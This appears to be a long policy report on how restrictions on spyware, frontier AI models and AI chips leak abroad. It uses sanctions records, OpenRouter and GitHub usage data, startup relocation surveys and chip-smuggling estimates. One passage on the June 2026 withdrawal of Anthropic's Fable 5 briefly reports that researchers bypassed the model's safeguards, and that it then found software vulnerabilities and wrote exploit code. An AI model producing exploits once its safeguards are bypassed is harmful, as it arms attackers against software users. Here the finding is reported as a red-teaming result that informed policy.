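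It is unknown how much the listing contributed to NSO's decline, because the company had other problems. Four months before the listing, an international group of journalists had published the Pegasus Project, an investigation into governments' use of the spyware. WhatsApp was also suing NSO for attacking its users, and an American court later ordered the company to pay $168 million in punitive damages.

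Americans also bought into companies their government was trying to weaken, which the Entity List did not prevent because it covers exports. In late 2024 the private equity firm AE Industrial Partners acquired Paragon, an Israeli vendor whose spyware the Italian government used against human rights defenders. In early 2025 the American company Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, which had been on the Entity List for more than three years. American investors bought NSO later that year, although the US government had refused in May to take it off the list.

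Graham and colleagues argue that this money undermines American policy, and they are right about the listed companies. It also brings the vendors' owners within reach of American courts and regulators. That could improve oversight if the government used its power over them, but American ownership alone is not evidence that it has.

Intellexa's record is more mixed. After the 2024 sanctions, Predator activity fell and then returned on new infrastructure. Replacing servers costs a vendor much less than replacing engineers, so the drop in visible activity might mean that Intellexa lost customers, or only that the operators were hiding after researchers identified their servers. The first round of sanctions also left out five companies in the group, including Passitora, which had sold to the intermediary that supplied Bangladesh.

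In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three Intellexa executives. Two months later a Greek court convicted four executives linked to the company, including Dilian, of offences such as illegal access to computer systems. They face up to eight years in prison, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). Prosecuting a person has an advantage over listing a company, because a founder cannot escape a conviction by registering a new firm.

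Pegasus is also still in use. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that Citizen Lab confirmed its first infection of 2026 on a student activist's phone. The attack ran from December 2025 to January 2026, more than four years after the listing. *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) describes researchers' findings, reported in October, that Pegasus had also targeted prominent Serbians, including a university rector and a prosecutor. These cases show that Pegasus survived the restrictions, but not how many more infections there would have been without them.

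Buying spyware can also weaken a government's control of its own surveillance. In December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that NSO "had full access" to what the previous government collected with Pegasus, including from his own communications. NSO has long denied having such access (Starks 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Amnesty International, which analysed NSO's internal documents, says the company runs part of the delivery system and monitors customers' systems. Amnesty also found evidence that Intellexa could reach its customers' systems remotely. If these accounts are right, a government that buys spyware may let a foreign company see its secrets, with no independent audit of what the company does with them.

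### The Pall Mall Process

France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together over the spread of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code for states. Governments that endorse the code agree to consider the risk of repression before licensing an export, and to license sales only to a specific user for a lawful purpose. The code also calls for financial and travel restrictions on people who behave irresponsibly. It explicitly mentions resellers and brokers, whom earlier American principles on surveillance technology left out.

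By September 2025, 26 states had endorsed the code, including the United States, Italy and Greece, but Israel and India had not. By SIPRI's count, only 15 of the 43 spyware makers are in endorsing states, so the code would not cover most vendors even if every endorsing state complied fully. A companion code for companies was still in progress in March 2026.

The European Union had also not passed a law of its own against the misuse of spyware by October 2026, as Panagiotopoulos (2026) points out in *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short*. By then, researchers knew of at least 18 EU officials and ten members of the European Parliament who had been targeted with spyware. One of the members was serving on the committee investigating Pegasus when his phone was hacked with it.

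## Usage data: the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

AI model use is easier to track than spyware sales because some services publish weekly figures for each model. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models in June 2026, researchers and journalists could use these figures to follow customers' responses almost day by day.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

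On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to anyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm briefing, calls this the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

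The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is correct, the ability that alarmed the government was already available from developers the order did not cover.

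On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

The order covered only two of Anthropic's models, so customers could switch to an older Anthropic model, another American company's model, or a Chinese open-weight model. Only customers who left Anthropic count towards leakage.

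### A surge that began before the order

OpenRouter is an American service that gives customers access to more than 400 models through a single connection. It has more than 8 million users, most of them engineers, and measures usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Nikkei Asia analysed OpenRouter's figures in an article that KrASIA republished as *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, more than double the figure at the end of May and 78 percent more than American models. The article argued that the order had made American services look unreliable and pushed companies towards Chinese models.

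The timing fits, but the rise began much earlier. Chinese models had overtaken American ones several times since February, when Gülen (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* that they had most of the platform's traffic. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models had led for 30 consecutive weeks as of 22 November, so the run began in the last week of April, more than six weeks before the order.

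The gap in token use between Chinese and American models may not have widened in June. Sureka's *Washington export curbs on Anthropic models lift competitive pressure from Chinese AI* summarises a Financial Times article, which reported that in the first two weeks of the month, the Chinese models among the 20 most used processed twice as many tokens as the American ones. That is a larger lead than the 78 percent at the end of June, although the two counts may cover different sets of models.

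*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, used OpenRouter's data to calculate each company's weekly share of tokens. The table groups the article's figures.

| Week in June | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | Z.ai (GLM) | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 13.9% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 11.6% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 12.0% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
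| 23–29 | 17.6% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 59.1% |

Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a few days after the order. GLM-5.2 seems to have taken more business from other Chinese models than from Anthropic, although the article concluded that GLM had absorbed most of Anthropic's lost share. Between the second week and the fourth, the four other Chinese companies lost 8.5 percentage points, while Anthropic lost 3.1. The combined share of all five Chinese companies fell from 67.6 to 65.8 percent.

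These figures are rough. The zeros for Z.ai leave out an older model, GLM-5.1, which handled nearly 2 percent of the traffic in early June, according to the article's daily count. The share of traffic going to companies outside the table grew from almost nothing to about 5 percent, and some of those companies may be Chinese.

The daily figures are more useful for separating the effect of the order from that of the launch. Z.ai's traffic was below its usual level on the three days after the order, 13 to 15 June. The first two were a weekend, but the third was an ordinary Monday. Traffic rose fivefold on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 came out, and most of that day's increase went to GLM-5.1. The order may still have contributed, because the launch probably attracted more attention while Fable 5 was unavailable.

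Even if every token Anthropic missed out on had gone to a Chinese model, that would explain less than a tenth of the Chinese surge. Anthropic handled 5.63 trillion tokens in the last week of June, about 1 trillion fewer than the 6.6 trillion it would have handled had it kept its 20.7 percent share of the growing total. Chinese models gained more than 12.5 trillion tokens over the month, by Nikkei Asia's count. This calculation combines two different counts and leaves out customers who left other American companies because they feared a similar order.

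Price better explains much of the rest. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) puts the price of a million output tokens at $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sureka puts the DeepSeek price at 87 cents. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its AI work to GLM and Kimi, and on 27 June its chief executive wrote that this and other steps had cut its AI spending nearly in half. Fable 5 was still unavailable then, but Coinbase made the move because of cost. Digital Today, a Korean news site, linked the Chinese lead to several American companies' move away from flat-rate subscriptions.

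OpenRouter also sells to users outside the United States. Some of them live in places where Anthropic does not offer its models, so the order could not have changed what they used.

### Programmers who lost the model

OpenRouter's totals have no comparison group. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) builds one from public GitHub records. Programmers on GitHub propose changes to a project as "pull requests", which become part of the project once merged (accepted). Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line to a pull request recording which model helped. Hua found 297 developers whose pull requests recorded the use of Fable 5 during the three days before the order, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and never Fable 5.

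In those three days, 82.3 percent of the first group's pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9 percent named Fable 5 and 74.6 percent named Opus 4.8. Most of the work Hua could trace therefore stayed on Anthropic's models, where the company could still watch for misuse.

The developers did not slow down either. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it, including work done without Claude. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 4.3, so the effect could be zero.

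Merging is a crude measure of quality. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, developers merged 95 percent of their own, and they would probably have accepted slightly worse code without noticing. Hua also sorted the work by the line that Claude Code adds, so the study could not detect developers who moved part of their work to GLM-5.2 or to an OpenAI model. The study still makes a mass departure from Anthropic's tools less likely than the OpenRouter headlines suggested.

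Many of the developers did not go back to Fable 5. Between 2 and 15 July, only 26.9 percent of their pull requests named it. The short ban may not be the only cause, because Anthropic had also changed the terms. Until 7 July subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to buy credits. A stricter safety filter also blocked more harmless programming requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. Some of this would have happened without the order, since Anthropic had said at the launch that Fable 5 would leave its subscription plans on 23 June (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the model cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, so paying customers had a reason to save it for their hardest work.

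### After access returned

The gap grew after 1 July, but it should have narrowed if the order had caused the Chinese surge and customers had then come back.

| Week | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | American models (trillion tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week of June | 25 | about 14 | 1.8 |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| 5–11 October | 86.7 | 19.0 | 4.6 |
| 16–22 November | 111.2 | 19.2 | 5.8 |

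The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the October figures from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and the November figures from Yicai Global's later article. The November totals include only the nine most-used models, and the earlier autumn totals probably do too. They therefore leave out a large part of the platform's traffic and cannot be compared exactly with June's, though the direction is clear. The only figure specific to American companies also rose. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Chinese models' share of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter had reached a record 58 percent by mid-July, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned.

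Either a permanent loss of trust in American suppliers or a trend already under way would produce this pattern, but there is more evidence for the trend. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in late November 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share coming from AI agents, programs that call a model many times to finish a task, rose from about a fifth to 79 percent. Agents reread their own work at every step, so their average request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. At that volume, small price differences matter a great deal, whatever the government does.

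Token counts also overstate how much business moved. Closed models, which customers can use only through their developers' services or licensed hosts, still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter in November. In software implementation, the largest task category, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of spending and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 10.1 percent, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), a report on the Chinese site China.org.cn. *Quantitative Analysis* puts GLM-5.2 at about 42,000 tokens per task and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 16,000, so a customer who switched from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would more than double their token count without doing any extra work. A leakage rate measured in tokens could therefore be several times as high as one measured in money.

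OpenRouter's software may prolong a shift in usage. Customers can let the service choose a model for them, and *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) explains that it picks the models other users called most often for similar tasks over the past seven days. A model that becomes popular for a week will therefore receive more requests from people who never chose it. The platform's figures leave out everything customers buy directly from AI companies or through the large cloud providers, where a business with an existing contract might be slower to switch.

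Even a small shift of customers to open-weight models reduces oversight, because Z.ai could not withdraw GLM-5.2 as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports that researchers found GLM-5.2 as good as the latest American models at finding security bugs, the kind of ability that had prompted the order. For this work, r in the backfire condition would be above 1. However, Z.ai would almost certainly have released GLM-5.2 without the order, so the order is responsible only for the additional people who used it.

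### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

Italy had earlier cut off a popular AI product at short notice. On 1 April 2023 its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns. OpenAI addressed the concerns, and Italians regained access at the end of the month. Economists again used GitHub activity to measure the effect, this time by comparing programmers in different countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days, then recovered. Total activity did not fall, and there was no effect among users without an affiliation.

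The same paper found that people quickly turned to tools for getting around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of interest in VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 points higher in Italy than it was estimated to have been without the ban. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 percent over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost time finding a way around the ban.

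Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. Output across all users did not change significantly, although Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. People who had joined GitHub since 2017 became more productive. They were about 10 percent more likely to do some recorded work in the first two working days, but the effect then shrank. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's coding advice in 2023 was often wrong and inexperienced programmers took time to notice. The ban may also have removed a distraction.

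People still cite the 50 percent drop in arguments about the harm of banning AI, but it is no longer a reliable estimate. Even the revised study covers only a few days, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. *Beyond Code* (2025), a second study of the ban, used France and Portugal for comparison and warns that differences between the countries' programmers could bias the estimates.

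A VPN worked in Italy because OpenAI blocked people by location and kept serving everyone else. Users who got around the ban went back to using OpenAI's service, where the company could still monitor their accounts, but they evaded the regulator that was trying to protect their data. In June 2026 a VPN was useless because Anthropic had switched the models off everywhere. Customers had to use a substitute, and many already had access to one from Anthropic. A nationality rule that Anthropic could have enforced selectively would probably have led to more circumvention, because Americans could have shared their access.

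### Whether any development moved

Training a competitive model takes months, and GLM-5.2 came out within days of the order, so Z.ai must have started work on it long before. Customers can change models in an afternoon, so GLM-5.2's popularity in June is at most evidence that usage shifted, and it is not evidence about new development.

On 15 June, the first trading day in Hong Kong after the order, Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent. The company was releasing GLM-5.2 at the same time and used the order to promote it, posting that frontier intelligence should not be subject to withdrawal "by a handful of rules at any moment". The price may have risen because of the new model, the order or both. According to Gordon, the shares had already gained more than 800 percent since January, so a rise of this size was less exceptional than it sounds. A higher share price can make it cheaper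 for a company to raise money for training, but it does not by itself mean a larger training run.

The extra usage probably paid for little development, because prices were very low and other companies can host an open-weight model without paying its developer. Shinichi Takayanagi of Boston Consulting Group, quoted by KrASIA, was more worried that cheap open models might force American companies to lower their prices, invest less and neglect safety.

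Governments talked about building or attracting AI companies. South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and after the order the founder of Upstage, a Korean AI company, called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, predicted that Middle Eastern countries would build their own models. Gordon, who collected these reactions, also reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, although OpenAI is another American supplier subject to the same export laws.

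Austria made the most direct attempt to move development. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner urging member states to explore establishing Anthropic in the European Union. He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not specify whether he wanted a subsidiary, European data storage or a looser arrangement, and he acknowledged that people would be sceptical. A European subsidiary would not necessarily have freed Anthropic from American controls, because the order applied to the models themselves and depended on their users' nationality. Neither Gordon nor Politis reports a laboratory, training run or group of engineers that left the United States because of the order.

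## Surveys and company moves: whether AI developers leave strict jurisdictions

Austria's offer to Anthropic ran opposite to the usual claim that European rules drive AI companies to the United States. The EU is a good place to check that claim because it adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the United States has no comparable federal law. Trade groups have surveyed European founders about whether they plan to leave, and economists have counted how many have left.

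### What founders say they will do

The *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, covered 113 AI startups in six EU countries in October and November 2022, when the Act was still a draft. Half expected the Act to slow AI innovation in Europe. Sixteen percent, or about 18 companies, were considering either giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. The survey combined these two options, so the figure does not show how many companies were considering a move.

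The respondents may also have misjudged the law. They classed between a third and a half of their systems as "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties for permitted systems, whereas the European Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent. Either the Commission's estimate was too low or many founders feared duties that would never apply to them. appliedAI acknowledges that it did not know how well the respondents understood the Act.

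CCIA's *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026) presents a newer survey of 155 founders and senior staff by DutchBasecamp, which helps startups expand abroad. It reports that 24 percent "are considering or have already relocated their headquarters", mainly because of regulation. This figure again combines people who have thought about moving with people who have moved. DutchBasecamp recruited respondents through its own network, partner organisations and open participation, so founders with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, used the results to press for looser EU rules. According to ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*, founders often complained about uncertainty over AI Act duties that did not yet apply to them.

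The wording of a question can also make leaving sound more likely. An interviewee in AI Magazine (2026) said that four in ten startups would consider leaving Europe if its problems went unresolved, but considering a move does not commit a company to one. A Dutch survey reported by Silicon Canals asked about relocation within two years. Of 45 startups that had raised money the previous year, 37 percent thought a move likely or very likely, and 41 percent thought it unlikely. These are about 17 and 18 companies, so a few different answers would have reversed the order.

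### How many companies move

Far fewer companies move than say they might. *New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research centre, found that 3.3 to 4.3 percent of European startups with venture capital had relocated abroad, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 percent of similar startups without it. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich had earlier found that 6 percent of 11,000 startups with venture capital in 17 European countries had relocated.

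| Group | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 113 AI startups, 2022 | considering giving up AI or leaving the EU | 16% |
| 155 founders, 2026 | considering moving headquarters, or already moved | 24% |
| 45 funded Dutch startups | likely to relocate within two years | 37% |
| Almost 17,000 startups with venture capital | relocated | 3.3–4.3% |
| 11,000 startups with venture capital | relocated | 6% |

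The recorded rates cover all kinds of startup, not only AI developers. They also understate the economic effect, because successful companies move more often. In the Munich study, the 6 percent of startups that relocated accounted for 17 percent of the value that all the startups created. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) cites an estimate that nearly 30 percent of European startups worth more than $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021.

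Most of these moves are partial. Domnick and colleagues found that 97 percent of the relocating companies kept operations in their home country, and that about a quarter of the chief executives stayed there too. By these figures, only about 20 of the almost 17,000 startups left completely.

The rates also vary too much within the EU for EU law to be the main cause. Science Business, a news service on research policy, reports that 14.9 percent of Romanian startups in the study relocated, compared with 1.9 percent in Spain and Italy. The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation apply in all three countries. EU rules could still raise the rate everywhere, but something else must explain why Romania's is almost eight times Spain's. Smaller countries with less venture capital generally lose more companies.

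This evidence cannot establish whether the AI Act causes companies to leave the EU, because the Act is too recent. The European Investment Bank's study looked for companies that moved between 2010 and 2024, the year the Act came into force, and the EU is still phasing in the Act's requirements.

### Why they move

For that study, consultants contacted 440 companies and used interviews with 71. Of these, 55 had moved to the United States, 13 to Britain, and one each to Dubai, Singapore and New Zealand. The founders mainly wanted customers and capital. The most important immediate trigger was investors' preference for American companies, and investors had explicitly asked for the move in 11 cases.

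Many of the companies did a "flip", in which the founders set up an American parent company that takes ownership of the European one. They usually hired sales staff in the United States, and one or more founders moved there for a time. All 71 kept their technical staff and research in the EU, where founders considered engineers highly skilled and good value. Some of the American companies were little more than shells for dealing with investors and customers. A flip therefore moves ownership and some sales jobs but hardly any development. The AI Act would still apply to a company that flipped if it kept selling its products in the EU.

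Founders described the AI Act as a barrier to experimentation and the GDPR as costly and uncertain, but they also objected to employment law, monthly tax filings and compulsory visits to a notary. The researchers interviewed hardly anyone who had the same complaints and stayed, so the study cannot show how often such complaints lead to a move.

Regulation might also drive AI developers abroad by influencing investors. Eleven of the 15 venture capital firms that appliedAI surveyed expected the AI Act to make European startups less competitive, and some planned to invest more in companies outside the EU. A founder who moved to the United States for that funding would tell an interviewer that the reason was capital, not regulation.

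Customer preferences can also keep AI companies in Europe. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, found that 93 percent of German companies prefer AI from Germany. Of the companies affected by the AI Act, 93 percent also expected compliance to take rather high or very high effort. Companies that prefer German AI may not be willing to pay more for it, but a developer that left would give up some of this advantage.

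### Leaving, withholding, complying and lobbying

The Dutch software company Bird, which runs a business messaging platform and sells a customer service chatbot, is among the best-known companies to blame the AI Act for moving operations abroad. In February 2025 its chief executive, Robert Vis, said it was moving most of its operations out of the Netherlands. TNW's *Dutch unicorn Bird flees ‘overregulated’ Europe for ‘global hubs’* (2025) quotes him blaming "the AI Act, financing, compensation, taxes, employment law". Bird planned three offices in the United States and others in Singapore, Dubai and Istanbul, but kept an office in Lithuania and its tax base in the Netherlands.

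Nine months later, Bird (2025) announced from Amsterdam its bid for a Dutch competitor. Vis said the deal would create "a European technology champion". In May 2026 the company cut about 20 percent of its staff, mostly in Europe. This time Vis gave closeness to customers as the main reason, according to Brussels Signal's *Dutch unicorn Bird slashes European workforce as CEO decries burden* (2026). American companies supplied 75 percent of Bird's revenue, and AI had automated some of the work. The jobs did leave Europe, but the AI Act seems to have been a minor cause.

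Brussels Signal lists other companies with European founders that are now based in the United States, including Hugging Face and the payroll company Remote. Both were already there when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Remote had chosen San Francisco when it started in 2019, and Hugging Face was based in New York.

A company can instead stay where it is and withhold a product from the strict market. In 2024 Apple said it would delay Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals. The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, quotes a European member who complains that such features often arrive late and in "degraded versions".

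The same group commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 small technology companies, published in October 2025. In the EU and Britain, 58 percent of AI developers said regulation had delayed a launch, compared with 44 percent in the United States, which has no general AI law. Most of the reported delay therefore exists even without such a law. Combining the EU with Britain also makes the survey a poor test of the AI Act, which does not apply to products sold only in Britain.

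Many developers comply. About a third of the European developers in the survey had removed or weakened features to meet requirements, while 60 percent had not, according to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. Among the largest companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Meta refused, accusing the EU of overreach, but stayed in the European market.

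Some of this compliance benefits people outside Europe through the Brussels Effect, because a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe usually sells the same model there.

Companies can also try to change a rule by threatening to leave. In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive had said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI rules. OpenAI stayed, and Brussels Signal has since reported that the company chose Madrid for its first Spanish office.

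Companies' threats to leave can influence rules even if no company moves. In 2026 the EU postponed some of the AI Act's deadlines, though CCIA complained that it had rejected more substantial changes. GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reports that the European official Henna Virkkunen denied in February 2025 that American pressure was behind the softening of EU rules. She said the aim was to encourage innovation and investment. If fear of losing companies contributed to the softening, a low relocation rate is partly a result of governments weakening rules to keep them.

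The US House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The measure did not become law.

### Investment after the GDPR

Economists have had longer to study the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the number of venture deals for EU technology companies then fell by roughly a quarter relative to the United States. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR had caused about a third of the apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones.

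These results count against the claim in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that investment flows towards regulated markets, at least in the short run. But the investment study covers a short period and uses the United States as its baseline, so a boom in American venture capital would look like a decline in Europe. The app study has the same weakness as the encryption surveys, since it gives a forgotten app the same weight as a popular one. Janssen and colleagues argue that the loss of apps still matters because nobody can predict which new ones will succeed.

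Neither study shows development moving abroad. The GDPR applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, so an app developer gains little by relocating. When an app disappears, the rule has stopped that activity, and the leakage rate could be zero.

### Countries that offer light rules

Britain offers some evidence on whether light AI rules attract companies from the EU, because it is nearby and has a large technology industry. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) explain in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the government left AI to existing regulators and, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of frontier models. Yet only about 7 percent of the relocating startups in the Commission's study went to Britain, while almost three-quarters went to the United States. DeepMind, Britain's leading AI laboratory, is not an example of relocation, since its founders started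 it in London in 2010, long before British and European AI rules diverged.

Founders interviewed for the European Investment Bank praised the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for flexible licences and for letting companies test products under supervision. But only one of the 71 companies had moved to Dubai, and because the Emirates also offer tax-free zones, it would be hard to attribute that move to AI rules.

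Argentina has made the most explicit offer. In June 2026 President Javier Milei promised in the Financial Times to keep AI "unregulated", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026). He also proposed competitive taxes and a "non-human corporation", a company that AI agents could run without human shareholders. The bill for these companies still requires a human to answer for their debts, according to TNW's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

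A separate bill, known as Super RIGI, would offer tax, customs and currency advantages for investments of more than $1 billion in new industries, including AI and semiconductors. The lower house passed it by 130 votes to 106 in June (Convergencia Latina, *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote*, 2026) and sent it to the Senate.

A company that moved to Argentina for its lack of AI rules would be relying on a promise that later governments could break. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists a pending Argentine bill that would regulate how AI systems process personal data, even when the operator is abroad.

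The incentives also suit few of the companies that usually move. Domnick and colleagues found that relocation is most common in a startup's first years and among companies with few physical assets. Such companies seldom have $1 billion to invest. A frontier developer building a data centre could qualify. In October 2025, before Milei's article, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced a letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina worth up to $25 billion. A letter of intent is not a commitment to build, and the plan depended on Patagonia's energy and on tax incentives that Argentina had offered since 2024. If the centre is built, OpenAI would add computing capacity abroad but remain an American company subject to American law.

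## Trade records and investigations: chips, foreign data centres, subsidiaries and distillation

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and leading American laboratories do not offer their models in mainland China. Chinese developers have therefore obtained American technology indirectly, by buying smuggled chips, renting chips in other countries, using subsidiaries abroad, and training their own models on the answers of American ones.

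Some of this is evasion and some is displacement. A laboratory in Beijing that trains a model on smuggled chips is evading the controls without moving its work, while one that rents a data centre in Malaysia has displaced its training abroad. Both routes make up for some of the computing power that the controls take away, so the leakage rate for chips is best measured as the share of that lost power that Chinese developers recover. Analysts count computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of an H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia that the controls have covered from the start.

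### Smuggled chips

Smuggling usually begins with a legal sale. A company outside China orders servers, supposedly for its own use, and brokers send them on to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dozens of vendors there advertise them, sometimes at twice the manufacturer's price.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The researchers multiplied the likely number of vendors by each one's likely annual sales. Press investigations suggested 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, so the range for the total was also wide, from about 20,000 to 800,000.

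Later estimates also cover 2025. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS figure by a year. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power for AI, presents a new model.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
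| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

These figures are not fully independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI also assumed that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were recent, powerful models, which raises its total in H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's second method starts with chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and press reports allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, and two companies account for about 90 percent of that. To allow for smuggling that nobody noticed, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this guess. Before any discount for false allegations, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply about 350,000 H100-equivalents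 in total. A rate of 10 percent would imply 2.8 million, more than twice what China had bought legally or made itself.

Customs records provide a check on smuggling claims that does not rely on vendors or prosecutors. According to Epoch AI's research collection *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade statistics seldom match exactly, but ordinary differences in how they classify goods would not easily explain a sixfold gap.

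Searches for individual transactions have found far less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in trade data for 2023 to 2025. Over six months, it also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and it says its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

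The best evidence that controls cause smuggling comes from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion of H20s when the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. Smugglers then brought in more than $1 billion of chips by July, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall after the United States lifted the restriction.

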